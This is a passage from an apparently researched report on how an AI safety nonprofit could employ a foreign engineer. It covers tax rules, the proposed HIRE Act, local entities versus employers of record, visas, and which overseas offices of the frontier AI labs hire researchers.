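British law is stricter, giving charity tax relief only to organisations under the jurisdiction of a UK court. The nonprofit therefore could not rely on its US status if it opened an office in London.

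A nonprofit that owes no tax may still have to file returns. If it had a permanent establishment in Germany, it would have to register with the tax office and file a corporate tax return each year, even to claim an exemption. In the US, charities that spend more than $10,000 a year on activities abroad generally report them on Schedule F of their annual return, Form 990, along with the number of employees, agents and contractors they have in each region. The nonprofit would pass that threshold in the engineer's first month. If it opened a German bank account that held more than $10,000 at any point in the year, it would also have to report the account to the US Treasury.

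### How the US taxes a lab's foreign research

A US frontier lab with a subsidiary in London already files British tax returns, so creating a permanent establishment there is less of a worry. US tax is a more expensive problem. Under the law Congress passed in July 2025, a company can deduct the cost of research in the United States from its taxable income immediately, but it must spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years (IRS, *Rev. Proc. 2025-28*, 2025). The law counts software development as research, so the rule covers most of what an AI lab's technical staff do.

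The 15 years start at the midpoint of the tax year in which the company spends the money, so in the first year it can deduct only half of one year's share. The table compares two labs that each spend $10 million on research in 2026, one in San Francisco and one abroad. Both have enough profit to use the deduction and pay federal tax at 21%.

| First tax year | Research in the US | Research abroad |
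|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Deduction | $10,000,000 | $333,333 |
| Left to deduct in later years | $0 | $9,666,667 |
| Reduction in federal tax | $2,100,000 | $70,000 |

The second lab pays $2.03 million more tax for 2026. It recovers this money by deducting $666,667 a year from 2027 to 2040 and the last $333,333 in 2041. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the delay costs it about $850,000. Considering only US tax, the lab would break even if the foreign research were about 10% cheaper.

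If a lab drops a line of research in its second year, it must still deduct the foreign costs on the original schedule. An account on Mondaq from mid-2026 describes both rules as still in force. Foreign research also doesn't qualify for the federal research tax credit, which covers some of the same work when a company does it in the US.

The rule depends on where the research takes place, so a lab cannot avoid it by paying a researcher in Berlin through an EOR or as a contractor. If a British subsidiary does the work and its American parent pays for it and owns the results, the parent generally has to spread the deduction for that payment over 15 years too. The subsidiary may get tax relief in Britain, which can offset part of the loss.

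A lab that makes no taxable profit would owe the same tax for 2026 either way, because it could not use a $10 million deduction that year. The rule would matter later, when the lab would have smaller past losses to set against its first profits. The Berkeley nonprofit can ignore the rule as long as its research income is exempt from US tax.

### The proposed tax on outsourcing

In autumn 2025, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a much blunter measure, the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act. It would put a 25% tax on payments that American businesses make to foreign people or companies for services that benefit consumers in the US. Businesses would also be unable to deduct these payments from their taxable income.

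For a lab that spent $10 million on researchers abroad, the tax would be $2.5 million if all the benefit went to American consumers and $1.25 million if half did. Losing the deduction could cost the lab up to another $2.1 million over time. The bill requires the Treasury to write rules against avoiding the tax through foreign subsidiaries, so the lab could not rely on a London office to avoid it.

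It is less clear whether the nonprofit would owe the tax. The tax covers only payments made "in the course of a trade or business", and a charity that publishes its research for free could argue that it has no consumers. Paid testing for labs would weaken that argument. At most, the nonprofit would owe about $45,000 a year, which is 25% of the $181,000 it would pay an EOR for the engineer.

The bill has not moved past committee. An attempt to pass it without a recorded vote failed in the Senate, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025), and it went to the Finance Committee in October 2025. PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *HIRE Act*, still showed no cosponsors or votes in August 2026. A narrower House bill, *H.R. 7559* (2026), would deny the deduction for outsourcing payments and went to the Ways and Means Committee in February 2026.

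Two bills share the short name "HIRE Act", so news about them can be confused. The second, the High-Skilled Immigration Reform for Employment Act, does not concern tax. EisnerAmper's *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* explains that the immigration bill's reintroduction in late November 2025 made some people think Moreno's bill was advancing.

The HIRE Act's text sets a start date of 1 January 2026, which is already past. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it. An employer budgeting for 2027 does not need to set money aside for the tax, but a multi-year contract with an EOR should state who would pay it.

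## Setting up a legal entity in the researcher's country

The Berkeley nonprofit could also employ the engineer through its own legal entity in Germany. The yearly filings would continue even if the entity employed nobody, so setting one up is worth the expense only once the nonprofit hires several people in the same country. Some work visas, though, are available only if the employer has its own entity in the country.

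### What an entity needs

The first decision is the legal form. Nonprofits in Britain and Singapore often choose a company limited by guarantee (CLG), which has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. A CLG that wants to be a charity has to apply separately to the charity regulator, which can take months.

In Britain, a branch costs more in registry fees than a new company. Companies House, the British company register, charges £124 to register a branch of an overseas company and £110 a year when it files its accounts. A new company pays £100 to register online and then £50 a year. With a branch, the nonprofit would also have to file its own accounts in Britain and would be directly liable for the branch's debts.

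A British company doesn't need a director who lives in Britain, but a Singaporean company needs at least one who lives in Singapore. Foreign founders also have to register through a licensed local provider, according to you.co's *Company Incorporation Singapore*. Many pay a nominee, a local resident who acts as director on their instructions. ACRA's *Step 4.3*, a guide from Singapore's company regulator, warns that every director carries full legal responsibility, whether or not they are active in running the company. A nominee must also tell the company whom they represent. A foreign researcher on a work pass should check with the authority that issued it before agreeing to be the director.

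The company must appoint a secretary within six months and, unless exempt, an auditor within three months. The small-company exemption covers only private companies, so a CLG, which is public, should budget for an audit.

The company then needs a bank account and a payroll. Banks ask who controls the company, so a nonprofit with no owners and a board in California can expect extra questions. In Britain the company registers as an employer with the tax authority, sets up a workplace pension and buys liability insurance. In Singapore it pays into the state savings scheme for citizens and permanent residents, but not for foreigners on work passes.

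Finally, the nonprofit and its new entity need a written agreement about money, either a service agreement or a grant. Under a service agreement, the entity does research for Berkeley and charges its costs plus a small margin, on which it normally pays local tax. Under a grant, the entity runs its own programme, and Berkeley approves the budget, asks for reports and can stop paying. A grant fits better if the entity is a British charity, because the trustees must put the charity's purposes ahead of Berkeley's preferences. For the same reason, charitable status abroad may not suit a nonprofit that wants full control. The nonprofit has to report the money to the IRS on Schedule F in either case.

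### What the organisation gains

The entity chooses the researcher's pension, leave and health cover, whereas an EOR often offers a standard package. In Britain and Singapore, the entity also normally owns the code she writes at work. It can then transfer the rights to all its employees' code to Berkeley in a single agreement.

A local entity can also sponsor visas. In Britain it needs a licence, which since 8 April 2026 has cost £611 for a small or charitable sponsor and £1,682 for a large one, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK Home Office Updates* (2026). The sponsor then pays an immigration skills charge for each worker. *UK visa sponsorship for employers*, the government's guide, says small sponsors pay £480 for the first year and £240 for each further six months, and may not pass the charge on to the worker.

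Suppose the nonprofit had a British company and hired the engineer in London for three years. The licence would cost £611, the skills charge £1,440 and her visa application £819, which comes to £2,870, or about $3,800 at $1.33 to the pound. A certificate fee and the health surcharge would add more than £3,000. With these included, the total would still be less than a tenth of the $103,265 that DHS wants to charge for a capped H-1B.

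The Home Office expects someone based in Britain to manage the sponsor licence, which is awkward for a new company whose first employee is the person who needs the visa. Singapore has no sponsor licence, and the company applies for a work pass for each hire.

Wanting local grants isn't always reason enough to set up an entity. Some public funders pay only organisations registered in their own country, but others are more flexible. FAR.AI had no office outside the United States when it won a European Commission contract to assess whether AI models could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It worked with two partners, SaferAI and SecureBio, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*. A nonprofit that wants a particular grant could look for a local partner before setting up an entity.

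### When an entity costs less than an EOR

Let *F* be what the entity costs in its first year, including set-up, and *f* the EOR's monthly fee per person. Salaries and social contributions are roughly the same either way, so they drop out. For *n* people the EOR charges 12*fn* a year, and the entity is cheaper when

*n* > *F* / (12*f*)

Deel and Remote both start at $599 a month. With *f* at that price, fees come to $7,188 a year per person. If the entity costs $50,000, the break-even is 6.96 people, so the entity is cheaper from the seventh person.

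The $50,000 is only an illustration, and official charges are far lower. Registering a British company and filing its first yearly statement costs £150, or about $200, a third of one month's EOR fee. In Singapore, Statrys, which sells this service, charges S$4,095 for incorporation, a secretary, a nominee director and an address. It estimates that these would cost between about S$2,300 and S$9,000 if bought separately. An employer that already has a local director and an address would pay only S$600 to S$1,500, according to Statrys' *Company Registration in Singapore*. These prices are mostly for ordinary private companies, and a CLG may cost more.

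These figures exclude the cost of accounts, payroll and an audit. The table adds rough assumptions for those and converts to US dollars at $1.33 to the pound and $0.78 to the Singapore dollar.

| First-year cost | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and required local services | £150 | S$4,095 |
| Visa sponsor licence | £611 | None |
| Accounts, payroll, insurance, legal advice and any audit (assumed) | £8,000 | S$15,000 |
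| **Total (*F*)** | **£8,761, or $11,650** | **S$19,095, or $14,890** |
| *F* divided by $7,188 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| **Entity is cheaper from** | **2 people** | **3 people** |

The assumed row makes up most of both totals, so an employer should get quotes for it before relying on the result. If a British accountant quoted £16,000 instead of £8,000, the break-even point would rise from two people to four.

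### Staff time, closure and legal limits

The largest omission is the organisation's own staff time. SASH, an AI safety organisation in Singapore, for example, started as a local community group in early 2025 and registered a company limited by guarantee on 29 December, according to companieshouse.sg's *SINGAPORE AI SAFETY HUB LTD*. In 2026 it was already setting up a second entity, Seabridge AI, in Britain.

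SASH's job advertisement *Head of Operations* lists tasks that include finishing the British incorporation, registering with the Charity Commission, getting a visa sponsor licence and deciding on a London office. The same person would move the Singapore team into an office for up to 40 people and overhaul payroll and hiring. SASH expected to pay $125,000 to $175,000 or more for the role.

If a manager on $150,000 spent a fifth of her first year on a new entity, her time would cost $30,000, more than both totals in the table combined. The break-even would rise to six people in Britain and seven in Singapore. The illustrative $50,000 is therefore not far off, but most of it is the cost of staff time. An EOR also takes some staff time, though much less.

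An entity is better value in its second year because the set-up costs are paid only once. Closing it costs more than the official fee. Companies House charges £13 to strike off a company online, but the organisation must first end the jobs lawfully, settle the company's taxes and stop trading for three months. An organisation using an EOR would also have to cover notice pay, but it would have no company to wind up. A nonprofit funded by two-year grants should consider these closing costs before setting up an entity.

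The break-even formula applies only when the employer can choose between an EOR and its own entity, and often it can't. A British EOR cannot sponsor a foreign researcher's visa just to fill a client's permanent job, so one hire who needs that sponsorship is enough to justify an entity. Germany's 18-month limit on leased workers has a similar effect on permanent posts.

A German company would have to direct the engineer's work itself, for example through a manager with real authority. If it existed only to employ her while a manager in Berkeley gave her tasks, the authorities could regard that as labour leasing too, even within one corporate group. An ordinary German limited company also needs €25,000 in share capital, at least half of it paid in before registration. The company can later spend that money on salaries, but the nonprofit has to supply it first.

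Direct employment from Berkeley avoids both difficulties, so the nonprofit should try that before it sets up a company for one engineer. If the immigration office rejects an employer without a German address, a German entity may be the only way to employ her there permanently. The nonprofit would then compare the entity's cost with the value of hiring her, not with an EOR's fee.

### How FAR.AI came to employ people in Singapore

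FAR.AI has used nearly every arrangement in turn. For most of 2022 it was not a separate legal entity and operated under a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. It became a separate nonprofit that October, according to *We are committed to transparency*, its page on finances and policies. Then called the Fund for Alignment Research, it told applicants that its roles were "not currently visa eligible" but that it could pay contractors outside the United States. Its operations manager was also to be a full-time contractor.

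By 2023, FAR.AI was offering employment. *AI Policy Researcher* (2023) said that FAR.AI might be able to sponsor visas for people working in Berkeley and that it could hire remotely in most countries. *Research Engineer*, published when FAR.AI had 19 staff, said that FAR.AI sponsored visas for in-person employees. Neither advertisement mentioned an employer of record (EOR), so a candidate abroad would have had to ask who their legal employer would be. Once FAR.AI had more than 30 staff, its advertisements said that people outside the United States would be employed through an EOR.

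In a late February 2026 version of *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI expected to have an office in Singapore in the third quarter. By May, *Research Engineer* named a Singaporean nonprofit company limited by guarantee (CLG) as the employer of staff there. The office opened on 30 July. The legal entity therefore seems to have existed at least two months before the office opened, as one would expect, since an entity has to sign the lease and run the payroll.

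*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) says FAR.AI opened the office to build a long-term presence in Asia and work more closely with three Singaporean institutions. FAR.AI and the government's media and technology regulator are testing how persuasive chatbots are. FAR.AI has also worked with the national cybersecurity agency on the security of AI agents, and it has research ties with the National University of Singapore. The announcement doesn't mention visas.

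The stated reasons for the office are credible because some of the joint work came before it, though a press release is written to please partners and might leave out a less flattering motive. FAR.AI could already hire people in most countries without an office, so it did not need one just to employ a researcher who couldn't enter the United States. It also had money to expand. It secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 and planned to double its research team and hold events in Asia, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). At that scale, saving on EOR fees is very unlikely to have been the main reason for opening the office.

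FAR.AI sponsors visas for in-person staff, so a candidate who cannot get one for Berkeley can now ask about working at its Singapore office.

It kept the older arrangements. According to its current *Research Engineer* advertisement, written when it had more than 50 staff, it hires people in the United States or Singapore as employees, and everyone else works through an EOR or as a contractor. The advertised health insurance and retirement plan cover only full-time employees in the United States, so a candidate for a job in Singapore would need to ask what the local company offers.

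### Sourcegraph's rule for choosing

Sourcegraph, a fully remote software company, has published the rules its recruiters follow when hiring in different countries. It employs people directly in the United States, Britain and Canada, where it has entities, and uses Deel as an EOR in Germany and Australia. In the other countries it supports, it hires on contract by default, with some allowances but no employee health benefits. Recruiters need approval before using an EOR for a role, and Sourcegraph considers the business need, the cost, compliance and whether Deel can support the country. Short projects, generally under three months, have a separate category.

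Sourcegraph tells recruiters who are unsure to ask before they make any commitment to a candidate, a practice that is also useful for a small nonprofit. Otherwise, a Berkeley manager could promise an engineer "a normal job" in the first interview and find out a month later that her permit rules out the employer of record he had in mind.

Defaulting to contracts is harder to recommend for full-time researchers because they may be misclassified as contractors. If the engineer were reclassified as an employee after two years, it could cost the nonprofit about $72,000, while two years of EOR fees would cost about $14,400. If the nonprofit passed the social contributions it saved on to a contractor, the EOR would be worth its fee whenever the chance of reclassification was above 20%, even before legal costs. If the insurer reviewed the engineer's status, her chance of being reclassified would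 be much higher than that, but nobody knows how likely a review is.

A nonprofit could keep Sourcegraph's first step and swap the other two, so that it tries an EOR before a contract.

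## What the frontier labs' overseas offices do

A frontier lab with an office abroad can offer a local job to a researcher who cannot get into the United States, but only if the office hires researchers. Most overseas offices sell AI models, support customers or deal with regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ researchers in London, and all three have put researchers in Zurich. The offices in Dublin and most of those in Asia do other work.

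### Where Anthropic advertises research jobs

A lab's job page is the quickest way to find out what each office does. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed seven research jobs outside the United States and more than 30 inside it. The table counts Anthropic's overseas vacancies on that date. The Safeguards team detects and blocks misuse of Anthropic's models. Customer engineers help the companies that buy those models to build software with them.

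| City | Research | Safeguards | Infrastructure and security | Other vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 5 | 4 | 8 | Sales, customer engineering, marketing, legal |
| Zurich | 2 | 0 | 2 | None |
| Dublin | 0 | 0 | 3 | Sales, finance, customer support, legal |
| Munich and Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sales, customer engineering |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sales, finance, customer engineering and support |
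| Bengaluru | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sales, finance, customer engineering |
| Seoul | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sales, finance, customer engineering |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sales, business operations |

Only one of the seven research jobs was clearly in safety. It was in London, on the Alignment Science team, which studies how to make models behave as their developers intend. The other four jobs in London and both jobs in Zurich were in model training. Anthropic's other safety research teams were hiring only in the United States. They included interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and the Frontier Red Team, whose testing of models for dangerous capabilities is the work closest to the Berlin engineer's.

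There may be more jobs than advertisements, because a lab often hires several people through one. The table omits five Anthropic fellowships with places in London because fellows must already have the right to work there.

Munich would be the simplest office for the engineer to join because she already lives in Germany. But she would have to give up research and instead help businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

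The count is more than seven months old, and Anthropic has since advertised other research jobs abroad, including one in Zurich in September (Anthropic, *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)*, 2026). *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026) reported that the company was looking for AI specialists there again in late November. The table shows which offices do research, but a candidate should check all three labs' current job pages before ruling a city in or out.

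### London

Google DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and kept its main office there after Google bought it in 2014. It employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. That is about five times as many as Anthropic and OpenAI have in London together, although the figure covers all staff, not just researchers. Google is also moving teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross, according to Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026).

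For a researcher who can't enter the United States, DeepMind has an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI because its headquarters and leaders are in London. If she joined the London office of either of the other two labs, she would be eight time zones from most of her colleagues.

Anthropic employed more than 200 people in London in April 2026, 60 of them AI researchers, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Anthropic was hiring people to train models in London that month, so the 60 presumably include some who do that work, and the number working on safety is probably a good deal smaller. Anthropic has taken a new office near Regent's Park with room for about 800 people.

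If researchers still made up 30% of the staff once the building was full, there would be about 240 of them. But Anthropic has not said how it will divide the new places, and it could fill most of them with salespeople and customer engineers.

OpenAI opened its London office in mid-2023, its first outside the United States, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. In February 2026 it had about 30 researchers there and announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It did not say how many people it would hire or how much it would spend.

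The work OpenAI described is promising for a safety researcher. The London team was already contributing to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and to the GPT-5.2 model. According to Tech.eu, OpenAI said that researchers there would "own key components" of its frontier models and strengthen its work on data, evaluation, alignment and reliability. An evaluations engineer would fit that description well but would still need to find a specific vacancy.

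OpenAI's London office also does much besides research. About 200 people work there in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. If the number of researchers had changed little since February, they made up roughly 15% of the office, half the share at Anthropic.

OpenAI's new building in King's Cross will have room for 544 people and should open in 2027. OpenAI had only secured the space by June 2026, when Constantin wrote that the building had already opened. OpenAI can put new staff in its existing London office, so candidates don't have to wait for the new one.

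OpenAI and Anthropic gave different reasons for expanding in London. OpenAI cited Britain's machine learning researchers and scientists, its universities and a culture of working across disciplines. Anthropic emphasized customers more. Pip White, who runs its business in northern Europe, said that large European companies and startups were choosing Claude and that "we're scaling to match". She also mentioned the supply of AI talent and British institutions that take AI safety seriously. Anthropic said the investment would deepen its relationship with the UK's AI safety infrastructure.

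Although neither company mentioned visas, "talent" could cover people who could move to Britain but not to California, as well as people who already live in Britain. Constantin reported that Mike Wiseman of the property developer British Land told CNBC that the rush to London was "all about talent". His company lets offices, so he is not a neutral source, and he did not say where the talent came from.

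British ministers promised to fast-track AI specialists and reimburse their visa fees, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. They had reason to act because visa applications from overseas tech workers had fallen by 11% in a quarter. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called OpenAI's decision to expand in London "a huge vote of confidence", though a minister would be expected to praise any large employer's arrival.

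This hiring raises the cost of recruiting in London for other employers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company's pay would be "very competitive" with DeepMind's. Senior AI engineers at Google in Britain receive packages well above £1 million, according to figures from the pay website Levels.fyi cited by City AM. Constantin warns that the American labs are bidding up pay for the people British startups need. Safety nonprofits that recruit engineers in London, such as Apollo Research, have the same problem.

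### Zurich

Google has had a large engineering office in Zurich for two decades, and Google DeepMind also has researchers there. OpenAI and Anthropic both started their Zurich offices by hiring people away from Google.

OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024. It had recruited three Google DeepMind researchers, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, according to Heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. They were hired to work on multimodal AI, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. The office was OpenAI's fifth in Europe, according to *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*, an article by the region's business promotion agency, Greater Zurich Area.

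All three left for Meta in June 2025, about six months after the announcement. Meta was building a superintelligence team and recruited four more OpenAI researchers the same month (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*).

A small office built around a few people can quickly lose its purpose. That matters more to a foreign researcher than to a Swiss one, because her right to live in the country may depend on her job. Before accepting a post at such an office, she should ask who else works there and what would happen to her role if the team's leader left. She should also check that OpenAI still hires researchers in Zurich before planning around it.

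Anthropic's Zurich office has lasted longer. It opened in early 2025 under Neil Houlsby, another former Google DeepMind researcher. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reports that about 20 people say on LinkedIn that they develop AI for Anthropic in Zurich, and that roughly half of them joined in the previous six months. The team could be somewhat larger, since not everyone keeps a LinkedIn profile.

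In November 2026, the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had leased about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former post office on the river Limmat. The space has room for about 150 people and should be ready in the first half of 2027. Earlier that month, the property firm Colliers had said that an international technology company, which it did not name, was taking the same amount of space in the building.

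The office mostly does research, and Anthropic described it as "research-focused" in autumn 2025. The Zurich pre-training team works mainly on multimodal models, according to Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The office has also hired for post-training, which turns the pre-trained model into the product that customers use. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* describes that job as improving the models' capabilities, alignment and safety.

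Anthropic's new office space in Zurich is also for AI research, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Seyfferth (2026), *Anthropic mietet in Zürich 2.500 Quadratmeter Bürofläche*. Some of the staff will probably do other work. In April, Anthropic was hiring two people in Zurich to manage its response to security incidents, and in June it advertised a job there on its Applied AI team, which works with customers, according to DataCareer's *Anthropic*.

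In spring 2026, Anthropic offered AI engineers and researchers in Zurich between 280,000 and 680,000 francs a year (about $336,000 to $816,000), according to Benn. The lowest salary was more than twice what the Berkeley nonprofit can pay the engineer. The average AI engineer in Switzerland earns about 113,600 francs.

*Tages-Anzeiger* estimated the office's rent at two million francs a year, or about 13,300 francs for each of the 150 places. That is less than 5% of the lowest advertised salary, so even an expensive building in central Zurich adds little to the cost of a researcher.

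Anthropic would not discuss its Zurich lease, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025, updated November 2026). It has given no reasons for the larger office, so its public statements don't reveal whether visas played a part. Local talent is the most likely attraction, given whom OpenAI and Anthropic hired first. Apple and Meta have also recently taken new offices in the city, so competition for those people will increase.

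### Dublin

Dublin is where OpenAI and Anthropic run much of their European business. Neither appears to do much research there.

OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin and employs more than 120 people in Ireland. In October 2026 it announced 200 more jobs, bringing its planned hiring there to 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). The new jobs are for salespeople, user support staff, privacy engineers and engineers who help customers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned to start moving into a larger office in the Docklands this month.

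OpenAI is also building an "applied AI lab" in Dublin. Stan explains that the lab will pair engineers with customers building products on OpenAI's existing models, and that it is not a research unit. An engineer who wants to test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities would not find that work there.

Regulation is an important reason to have a real office in Ireland. Under EU data protection law, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the member state where it has its main European establishment. In February 2024, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as OpenAI's single establishment in the EU. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the Italian regulator's €15 million fine against OpenAI because the Irish regulator had taken over responsibility. To keep this status, the Irish office has to make real decisions about how OpenAI uses personal data, which may be one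 reason it is hiring privacy engineers.

OpenAI announced its Irish expansion two days before Dublin hosted an international AI summit, when the Irish government was especially keen for good news. IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investors, supported the expansion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said Ireland had been critical to the company's success in Europe.

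Anthropic's Dublin office has a similar mix of staff. Its vacancies in April included jobs for accountants, a payroll specialist, a lawyer, a customer support manager and people to sell to startups. The three engineering jobs were in inference (running finished models for users) and in keeping the service reliable, not in safety research.

Anthropic attributed its growth in Dublin and London to demand. In autumn 2025 it announced more than 100 new roles across the two offices, after its business customers had grown from under 1,000 to over 300,000 in two years. Neither company cited visas as a reason to expand in Dublin.

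### Tokyo, Singapore and the other Asia-Pacific offices

OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024, and Anthropic chose the same city in 2025. Anthropic's vacancies there in April 2026 were for salespeople to work with Japanese manufacturers, retailers, telecoms companies and banks, and for engineers and support staff to help those customers. Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, presented the expansion as a way to serve companies "from financial services in London to manufacturing in Tokyo" that he said were relying on Claude.

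Anthropic's offices in Bengaluru, Seoul and Sydney are similar, and none of them was hiring researchers in April. In Bengaluru the company was looking for a head of enterprise sales and for engineers to work with customers and charities. Anthropic said in 2025 that people in South Korea, Australia and Singapore used Claude more per head than Americans did, so it has a commercial reason to be in those countries.

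Bengaluru is still worth considering for the engineer. As an Indian citizen, she could work there without a permit, and Google DeepMind has a research team in the city. But she would have to leave Berlin, and she would have few other safety employers to turn to if the job went badly.

Singapore is the most interesting of these cities for someone who works on evaluations. Anthropic opened an office there in October 2026 and signed a memorandum of understanding with the government on AI safety, security and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The two sides plan to exchange technical knowledge about testing models and responding to incidents, but that work could just as well go to the Frontier Red Team in San Francisco as to staff in Singapore.

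Anthropic has not said how many people it will employ in Singapore, but it planned to hire locally, according to CNA's *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October, hire locally* (2026). The jobs it advertised there in May were managing large sales contracts and leading its public policy work in Southeast Asia, according to Built In Singapore's *Anthropic*. These jobs suggest that the office handles business sales and government relations.

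OpenAI announced its own applied AI lab in Singapore in May 2026, with S$300 million (about $235 million) and roughly 200 planned jobs. Like the one in Dublin, it helps customers use existing models. Google DeepMind is the exception, because the lab it announced in Singapore in November 2025 is for research. A safety researcher who wants to live there could start with DeepMind and also consider FAR.AI, whose local office works on AI safety.

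Anthropic and OpenAI have presented these offices as a response to customers and governments, not as a place for staff who cannot get US visas. An office with no research jobs would also be of little use to a researcher who cannot get one.

### British and Swiss work permits

A researcher who avoids the H-1B by taking a job in London or Zurich still needs a local permit, unless her citizenship gives her the right to work there. The engineer's German permit doesn't allow her to work in Britain or Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Even an EU Blue Card doesn't cover Ireland, which opted out of the scheme.

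In Britain, the usual route is a Skilled Worker visa, for which the lab issues a certificate of sponsorship. The Home Office normally decides applications from abroad within three weeks. A large employer pays an immigration skills charge of £1,320 a year, nearly three times what a small one pays. Including that charge, the certificate, the visa fee and the health surcharge, a three-year visa would cost about £8,400 ($11,200). Britain has no annual cap or lottery for these visas, so the lab can apply at any time of year. A researcher with a strong record can also apply for a Global Talent visa, which does not tie her to one employer.

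Switzerland is cheaper, with official fees of a few hundred francs, but slower and less certain. To hire an Indian citizen, the employer normally has to show that it could not find a suitable candidate in Switzerland, the EU or the neighbouring countries that share its labour market. The canton and then the federal government must approve the permit, which usually takes two to three months, including the visa. Permits also count against a national quota, which for 2026 is 8,500 for workers from most countries outside Europe.

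| | London | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Official cost for three years | About $11,200 | A few hundred francs |
| Usual time after the job offer | About a month | Two to three months |
| Annual limit | None | National quota |
| Must the employer look for local candidates first? | No | Normally yes |

These costs hardly matter to a frontier lab. Switzerland's requirement to search for local candidates is a more serious obstacle, though it should be easier to satisfy for a rare specialist in multimodal models than for a good general software engineer.

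Anthropic also applies its limited promise of visa help and its 25% attendance rule to jobs abroad, according to General Catalyst's *Startup Partnerships*, a July 2026 listing for a job covering France and southern Europe. So the engineer could not take a London job and stay in Berlin full-time.

### Which office could hire the engineer

The engineer's best chance is in London. All three labs do research there, and OpenAI says its London team's work includes evaluation. She could look for an engineering job at Anthropic, in Safeguards or on the Alignment Science team, or apply to DeepMind, whose main office is in London.

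Zurich is a weaker match because most of Anthropic's jobs there involve training models. The cybersecurity job from September is the closest to her current work. Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving it tasks and rewarding success, so someone has to build tasks that a computer can score automatically, much as an evaluations engineer does. But her tasks would now make the model better at cybersecurity instead of measuring how dangerous it is. Some safety researchers would be uncomfortable with that, and she should decide how she feels about it before the interview.

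Suppose she applies to both offices in mid-December 2026 and receives offers in early February. She shouldn't resign until she has her permit. A British visa could arrive in early March. German law would then let her give four weeks' notice ending on 15 April, so she could start in London in mid-April 2027. A Swiss permit would take until April or early May, so she could start in Zurich between mid-May and mid-June.

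Many German contracts require three months' notice instead of four weeks, which would delay each date by about two months. Even then, she could start in either city before October 2027, the earliest date for a capped H-1B in Berkeley. The labs' hiring is less predictable than the permits, because the labs turn down many good engineers and may not have the right vacancy in December.

The Berkeley nonprofit gains nothing from any of this, and it cannot match the pay. It can offer her a much faster decision and a job testing models for danger, which she could do without leaving Berlin. If it made her an offer this month and the immigration office agreed to the change of employer in January, she could start by early March, before she could have resigned if she were waiting for a British visa.

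## Do visa limits lead employers to hire abroad?

The frontier labs have not named visas as a reason for their overseas offices, but they might have that reason without saying so. Economists who studied the records of thousands of other companies found that when multinationals lose visas, they make up for some of them by hiring abroad, while startups that lose visas tend to do worse.

### What multinationals did when they lost visas

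Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, combined confidential government surveys with visa records. The surveys covered how many people 2,263 US multinationals employed in each foreign country between 1994 and 2014, and the visa records showed how many H-1B workers each company had asked for and how many it got.

Glennon couldn't measure the effect of visa limits by comparing companies that use many H-1Bs with companies that use few. A fast-growing software company wants more foreign engineers in California and may also be opening an office in Bengaluru, so H-1B use and overseas offices would rise together even if visas had no effect on offices. She needed changes in the supply of visas that were unrelated to companies' own plans, and she found two.

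In fiscal year 2004 the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1Bs in 2001, when there were enough for everyone, with companies that had not applied for any. After the cut, the heavy users' foreign workforce grew by 27% more. The heavy users had not been growing faster abroad before the cut, and the effect remained when Glennon allowed for separate trends in each country, which suggests that the booms in India and China don't explain the difference.

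In April 2007 and April 2008, USCIS received far more petitions than it had visas, so a computer picked the winners at random. Like a medical trial that assigns a drug by coin toss, a lottery helps separate cause from coincidence. Before the draw, the employers that lose are on average no more ambitious than those that win, and no keener to open an office in India. If the losers then hire more people abroad, the lost visas are the likely reason.

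For each visa they failed to get, companies added about 0.4 jobs at their foreign offices. A company that failed to get five visas would therefore hire about two more people abroad. Glennon found no sign that companies hired more people in the US to fill the remaining jobs.

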